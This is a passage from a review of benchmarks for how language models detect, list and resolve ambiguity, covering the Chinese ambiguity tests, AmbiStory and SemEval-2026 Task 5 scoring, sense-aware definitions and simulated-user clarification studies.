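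Every model had higher average entropy for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones. For Qwen3 14B, the averages were 1.20 and 0.98 before it was trained to follow instructions, and 0.31 and 0.24 afterwards. The instruction-trained model varied its translations of ambiguous sentences less than the earlier version varied its translations of unambiguous ones. An entropy value alone therefore doesn't show whether a sentence is ambiguous, and entropy is mainly useful for comparing sentences within one model.

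One Chinese phrase can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before instruction training, Qwen3 8B gave the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%. After instruction training, Qwen3 8B always gave the first meaning and Qwen3 14B always gave the second. Both translations are valid, but a user who saw only one would have no sign of the other meaning.

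### Listing every meaning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, also scored whether models could list a sentence's readings. Each of their 900 ambiguous sentences comes with some context and all the interpretations that annotators found plausible. A strong language model counted how many of these interpretations appeared in a reply.

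DeepSeek-R1 did best, finding 39.7% of the meanings, with an F1 of 55.5. Telling it that the sentence was ambiguous raised its F1 by less than a point, and the same hint made four of the eight models do worse, by up to 2.6 points. None of the eight matched the full list of meanings for any sentence. This is surprising because many of the sentences have only two readings, so the matching may have been too strict.

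If F1 combines precision and recall in the usual way, DeepSeek-R1's precision was about 92%, so nearly all the meanings that received a mark were on the annotators' list, and its main error was giving too few. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that models overthink and invent far-fetched meanings.

In detecting ambiguity on the same data, DeepSeek-R1 was right 65.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on part of the dataset reached 94.7%. The classifier may have learned the annotators' style instead of ambiguity, since sentences rewritten to be clear tend to be longer, and sentence length was one of its inputs. Giving DeepSeek-R1 similar labelled examples raised its macro-averaged F1 from 62.6 to 87.0. The model may have learned the same cues, or what the annotators meant by "ambiguous".

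### Detecting, listing and choosing

Yes-or-no questions and the option to answer "ambiguous" test whether a model detects ambiguity, provided that the benchmark includes clear sentences and reports both missed ambiguities and false alarms. Asking a model to write out the readings tests whether it can list them. Choosing a referent or producing a single translation tests only which reading a model settles on. AmbiEnt's label sets fall between detection and listing, because a model has to work out that the readings have different consequences but doesn't have to explain the readings. Its true-or-false statements test whether a model accepts a reading that someone else has found.

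Testing a model on the same sentence in all three main formats would help show why it fails. Suppose a model translates the Chinese phrase as "protect the owner's cat" every time. If it can write out both readings on request, it can produce the other reading but left it out of the translation. If it lists only one reading even when told that there are two, it has probably missed the other reading, "the cat that protects its owner". If it lists both but answers that the phrase is unambiguous, the problem is the word "ambiguous", and a clearer question may fix it.

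## Ratings and conversations when context does not settle the meaning

Suppose 60% of careful readers take "date" in the unfinished AmbiStory story to mean a romantic outing, and 40% take it to mean the fruit. If the majority meaning were the only gold label, a model that always picked it would score 100% on items like this, while the readers would average 60%.

Benchmarks avoid this problem when they have the model predict human ratings or test it in conversation, where it can mention other readings or ask a question.

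### How AmbiStory collects its ratings

Gehring and Roth needed words with two meanings that could both fit one sentence, so they took their word pairs from a collection of puns. Crowdworkers wrote an ambiguous sentence for each pair, and GPT-4o wrote three sentences to go before it. Two more crowdworkers then each wrote an ending that favoured one of the meanings.

The clues are indirect and sometimes conflict. In one story, a man rehearses for years and waits for his "cue" in front of a large audience, and the ending reveals that he is about to play snooker. People rated the billiards-stick meaning 2.8 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4o rated it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rated it 5. Gehring and Roth think the word "snooker" misled the models.

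Each setup produces three stories, two with different endings and one without an ending. Each story has two meanings to rate, which makes six samples per setup and 3,798 in all. The training set has 2,280 samples, the development set 588 and the test set 930. No ambiguous word appears in more than one set, so a system can't do well by memorising how people rated a particular word.

One version of the paper's full text gives 19,049 ratings, but the Gehring and Roth abstract in the publisher's record gives 19,701, which is the figure to cite. The difference has little practical importance because both versions have 1,899 stories and both totals exceed the 18,990 ratings needed for five per sample.

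Switching from one ending to the other changed a meaning's average rating by 1.18 points. But raters did not agree significantly more about stories with an ending than about stories without one. Often, some raters found a story clear and gave a 1 or a 5, while others found it ambiguous and gave a middle rating. Rare meanings also caused disagreement. For "The blankets in the hotel were pretty lousy", everyone gave the meaning "very bad" a 5, but "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s.

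### Accuracy within one standard deviation

One of the two measures in SemEval-2026 Task 5, the competition based on these stories, was the rule that accepts ratings within one standard deviation of the human average. Suppose five people rate a meaning 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5:

mean = 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4

standard deviation = √(13.2 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.62

The 13.2 is the sum of the squared distances from the mean. Any rating between 1.78 and 5.02 is correct, so a model can answer 2, 3, 4 or 5. A program that always answers 3 gets this item right, although none of the five people chose 3. (Some programs divide by 4 instead of 5, which gives 1.82 and accepts the same four answers.)

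When people nearly agree, the standard deviation alone would be too strict a tolerance. Ratings of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so an answer of 4 would be wrong even though one person gave it. SemEval's official rule sets a minimum tolerance of one point, which makes both 4 and 5 correct. But it also makes 3 correct for every sample with an average between 2 and 4, and 4 correct for every sample with an average between 3 and 5. This largely explains why always answering 4 scores 56%.

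The rule can also reject a common opinion. Islam and Erana (2026), in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, give the example of ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.67. Under the rule, 2 and 3 are correct, although nobody chose them, and 1, which two of the five people chose, is wrong.

The competition's other measure, Spearman's rank correlation, ignores the size of the ratings and compares their order. If there are no ties among n samples, it is:

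ρ = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For example, if a model ranks four samples in the same order as people except for swapping the middle two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The correlation is undefined for a program that always answers 3, because it doesn't rank the samples. However, rank correlation only measures order, so a model could get a perfect score while rating every sample far too low.

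In *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*, a notice to competitors, Gehring (2026) made the average of the two measures the deciding score. A system that always answers 4 would average 0.28 if its undefined correlation counts as zero.

### Results of the 2026 competition

*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, by Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), describes an entry that prompts GPT-4o to judge separately whether the opening, the ambiguous sentence and the ending support the proposed meaning, and then to follow fixed rules. If the ending clearly contradicts the meaning, the rating must be 1 or 2. If the evidence is mixed, the model should choose the lower plausible rating. In one story, a man saves money for an anniversary, tells his girlfriend he will give her a ring, and finally buys a special piece of jewellery. The ending rules out reading "ring" as "a characteristic sound", a meaning that people rated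 1.

The table compares this entry with others on the test set. Kara, another competitor, trained a system to account for human uncertainty. Gehring and Roth calculated the human figure by comparing each rater with the others who had rated the same samples, then averaging the scores of the best rater in each group.

| System | Accuracy within one standard deviation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
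| SRCB, first place | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Islam and Erana, ten models, after the competition | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Kara | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Best human rater in each group | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Islam and Erana, fourth place | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini alone, tested by Islam and Erana | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o with structured prompt, Wu and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 with the same prompt | 0.76 | 0.72 |
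| Always answering 4 | 0.56 | undefined |

(Both Kara and Wu and colleagues report finishing ninth. Kara's scores fit that position much better, because their average is close to that of the fourth-placed system.)

The winning system beat the best human raters on both measures, but it didn't necessarily understand the stories better. The raters gave their own opinions, while the systems predicted the average opinion, so a rater with a minority view lost points even without misreading the story.

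Wu and colleagues conclude that prompt design matters more than model size, since GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o with the structured prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.76 when the structured prompt replaced one with five worked examples. But the structured prompt may have lowered some models' scores. GPT-5 mini scored only 0.74 with it, compared with 0.86 in Islam and Erana's tests. One of the prompt's rules allows a rating of 5 only if the ending explicitly confirms the meaning, but a third of the stories have no ending. People's average rating still rounded to 5 for 13.6% of the samples without an ending.

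Averaging several models' ratings helped Islam and Erana more than any prompt did. In development tests, even the average of their three weakest models matched the best single model. Averaging makes sense when the target is itself an average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out and the combined rating can fall between whole numbers. Their best type of prompt showed both meanings together, which gave the models information that the human raters did not have. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74.

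But averaging doesn't always help. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* combined five models, including two small ones that did poorly on their own, and none of the reported combinations clearly beat GPT-4o alone on the test set.

Neither measure tests whether a model can predict when people disagree. Five ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, so an answer of 3 is correct for both. In the first case everyone is unsure, while in the second most people are sure but contradict one another. The SwanNLP team trained small models to produce five ratings at once, imitating five people, and this lowered accuracy in every test. But the team scored only the combined rating, so the results don't show whether the spread was realistic. Scoring the predicted spread directly would test this, although five human ratings per sample give only a rough estimate of how widely people differ.

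### Definitions that mention other meanings

A chatbot user usually wants an answer rather than a rating. In their study of words defined without a sentence, Ellinger and colleagues call a response sense-aware if it does any of the following:

- gives more than one meaning
- states that the word has other meanings
- asks for the context

Completeness is the stricter measure, on which GPT-4o mini fell from 78% to 1%. A response that lists only some of the meanings gets no credit on it unless the response also does one of the last two things. The table shows how often five models gave sense-aware definitions of English nouns under three prompts.

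| Model | Ordinary request | "In simple language" | "Like I am 5 years old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 71% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 61% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 73% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93% | 83% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 61% | 11% |

All five models mentioned other meanings far less often when asked to keep things simple. Ellinger and colleagues argue that a simple answer can still mention that other meanings exist. A reminder in the prompt that some words have more than one meaning raised completeness by 29 to 51 points for the five-year-old version of the request, so the models could have given more meanings than they did. But the same reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's completeness by 17 points for the ordinary request.

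Completeness depends heavily on whether a model adds a note about other meanings. With the ordinary request, DeepSeek-V3 covered every meaning in 54% of its responses, more than any other model, but had the lowest completeness because it seldom added such a note. A model that ended every definition with "this word may have other meanings" would score 100%, even if it gave only one meaning. The study tested only words with more than one meaning, so it could not detect a model that also adds the note to words with just one. It also did not check whether the definitions were correct.

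### What "it" refers to

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), a follow-up study, does include clear questions. The conversation mentions a few things, such as a helicopter and a drum, and the user then asks "Why can it fly?" Only the helicopter can fly, so the question is clear. In the ambiguous version, the conversation also mentions an owl.

For the ambiguous questions, a response counts as correct if it asks for clarification, hedges while naming at least one of the things mentioned, or answers for both the helicopter and the owl. GPT-4.1 mini graded the responses, and its labels for response type matched a human's in 98% of 500 cases.

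All five models answered at least 90% of the clear questions correctly in each of five languages. On the ambiguous ones, GPT-4o was right 81% of the time in English, but GPT-4o mini stayed below 13% in every language. A request for simple language again lowered scores considerably. Averaged across languages, the best score fell from 70% with the ordinary prompt to 38% with the simple prompt. With the simple prompt, models gave a plain answer about 97% of the time, usually without hedging or asking anything.

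A request for clarification always counts as correct, so a model that always asked "What do you mean by 'it'?" would score 100% on both sets, including the questions where only the helicopter can fly. Ellinger and Groh partly correct for this by also reporting "direct" responses, which name everything that fits the question and nothing else. Only about 45% of GPT-4o's correct English responses to the ambiguous questions were direct.

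### Conversations with a simulated user

These tests stop after one response, so they can't show whether a clarifying question helps. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets a model talk with a simulated user for up to 10 turns. It uses ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, database queries from Ambrosia and chart requests from nvBench 2.0.

The researchers give the simulated user a specific reading of the question, written as a short list of preferences. For the question about Clay Matthews's sacks, the list might contain only "Clay Matthews III". If the model gives the father's total, the user replies with the preference that the answer violated. If the model asks which Matthews is meant, the user gives the same information. If it asks about something not on the list, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when the answer fits the preferences,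 and the researchers then check whether it is correct.

The study counts three kinds of problem in each conversation:

- incorrect assumptions, which the user has to correct
- repeated questions, about something the model has already asked or the user has already settled
- irrelevant questions, about something the user has no preference on

Irrelevant questions count less early in a conversation, when the model knows little about what the user wants:

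weight = 1 ÷ readings^(1 − preferences settled ÷ all preferences)

When there are two readings and one preference, an irrelevant question counts as 1/2 before the preference is settled and 1 afterwards. A conversation is clean if it has none of the three problems.

The table shows accuracy and clean conversations for models that received no hint that the requests were ambiguous.

| Model | AmbigQA: accurate / clean | Databases: accurate / clean | Charts: accurate / clean |
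|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% / 31% | 53% / 38% | 69% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% / 32% | 66% / 36% | 69% / 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 31% / 23% | 45% / 36% | 52% / 16% |
| Phi-4 | 34% / 22% | 45% / 35% | 49% / 16% |

The two open models at the bottom were much less accurate, especially on AmbigQA, where they probably lacked the facts. The clean rates were closer together and low for all four models. The models almost always answered immediately and often used the best-known reading, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one.

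Dutta and colleagues run each request once for every reading it has. A model that never asked for clarification and always answered with one of the listed readings would therefore have a clean conversation for exactly one version of each request. AmbigQA's 1,142 questions have 3,649 versions, so this baseline model's clean rate would be 31%, almost the same as Claude's and GPT-5.4's. The baseline is 42% for databases and 33% for charts, higher than any model's result. On those two tasks, the first attempt presumably often matched none of the listed readings.

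### What the simulated user adds to the score

Claude reached the user's intended reading without any problem in 31% of the AmbigQA conversations, yet 65% of its final answers were correct. It rarely asked repeated or irrelevant questions, so it must have made an incorrect assumption in nearly all the other conversations. At least about half of its correct answers therefore came after the simulated user had corrected it.

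Real users may not be able to do this, because the father's total, 69.5 sacks, is a believable answer for someone who wants the son's. The simulated user always detects the mistake because it has the correct reading. The final accuracy is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it has the intended reading than of how often a real user would get the right answer.

The choice of simulator can also affect the score. Dutta and colleagues compared theirs with an ordinary one, in which a language model plays the user more freely. With the ordinary simulator, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% when GPT-5 played the user and 45% when the weaker Phi-4 did. With their simulator, it was 62% with either. A model grader found that the ordinary simulator more often revealed information too early or accepted an answer that didn't fit the simulated user's preferences.

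Restricting the simulated user to a list of preferences makes the results more stable, but faults in the list carry over to the scores. The AmbigQA preferences come from its annotated readings, which are incomplete. If a model asks a sensible question about a missing reading, the simulated user dismisses the question, and it counts as irrelevant. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only substitutes for real dissatisfaction.

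### When assuming is better than asking

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. The table shows the average number of each problem per AmbigQA conversation.

| Instructions | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Consider whether a follow-up question is needed | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 30% |
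| Ask if eight sampled readings differ enough | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 30% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Rules based on earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever a request was ambiguous prevented about 0.5 incorrect assumptions per conversation but added about 2.6 poor questions, or roughly five for each mistake avoided. The model often kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already settled. For charts, the same instruction added only about 1.6 poor questions per mistake avoided and raised the clean rate from 20% to 30%. Charts have a limited number of things to ask about, such as which column goes on which axis, so the questions were more often useful.

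On AmbigQA, models made no fewer incorrect assumptions when they sampled several readings of a question and asked for clarification only if the readings differed. The samples may have agreed too often, as when instruction-trained models translated an ambiguous Chinese phrase the same way 50 times.

The rules based on earlier mistakes worked best. They added about one poor question for each incorrect assumption they prevented. An AI coding agent wrote these rules after reviewing 600 conversations from the same three benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be specific to those benchmarks.

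Whether to ask depends on how likely the best guess is to be right and on how much a mistake would cost. If a question always reveals the intended reading, asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − probability that the guess is right) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a question

If a wrong answer is five times as bad for a user as a clarifying question, the model should assume a reading only when it is more than 80% sure of it. The benchmark makes assuming look worse than it often is, because it gives every reading equal weight. With about three readings per question, even the best guess is scored as right only about a third of the time, whereas in real use nearly everyone might mean the same thing.

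How harmful a mistake is also depends on whether the user can see it. Users can fairly easily spot a chart with the wrong column on its axis, but they can't tell from a bare "69.5" that it refers to the father. Replying "Clay Matthews Jr. had 69.5 sacks" shows them which man the model assumed they meant, without adding a turn.

When the answer is short, giving both totals with both names is probably better than asking or guessing. Ellinger and Groh's scoring would give credit for this reply. Dutta and colleagues instead treat each answer in such a reply as a separate assumption, so their results can't show when covering several readings is the best choice. Their clean rate also doesn't penalize a relevant question, however obvious the likely answer. A model that always asked the right question would score 100%, even if most users would have preferred an immediate answer.
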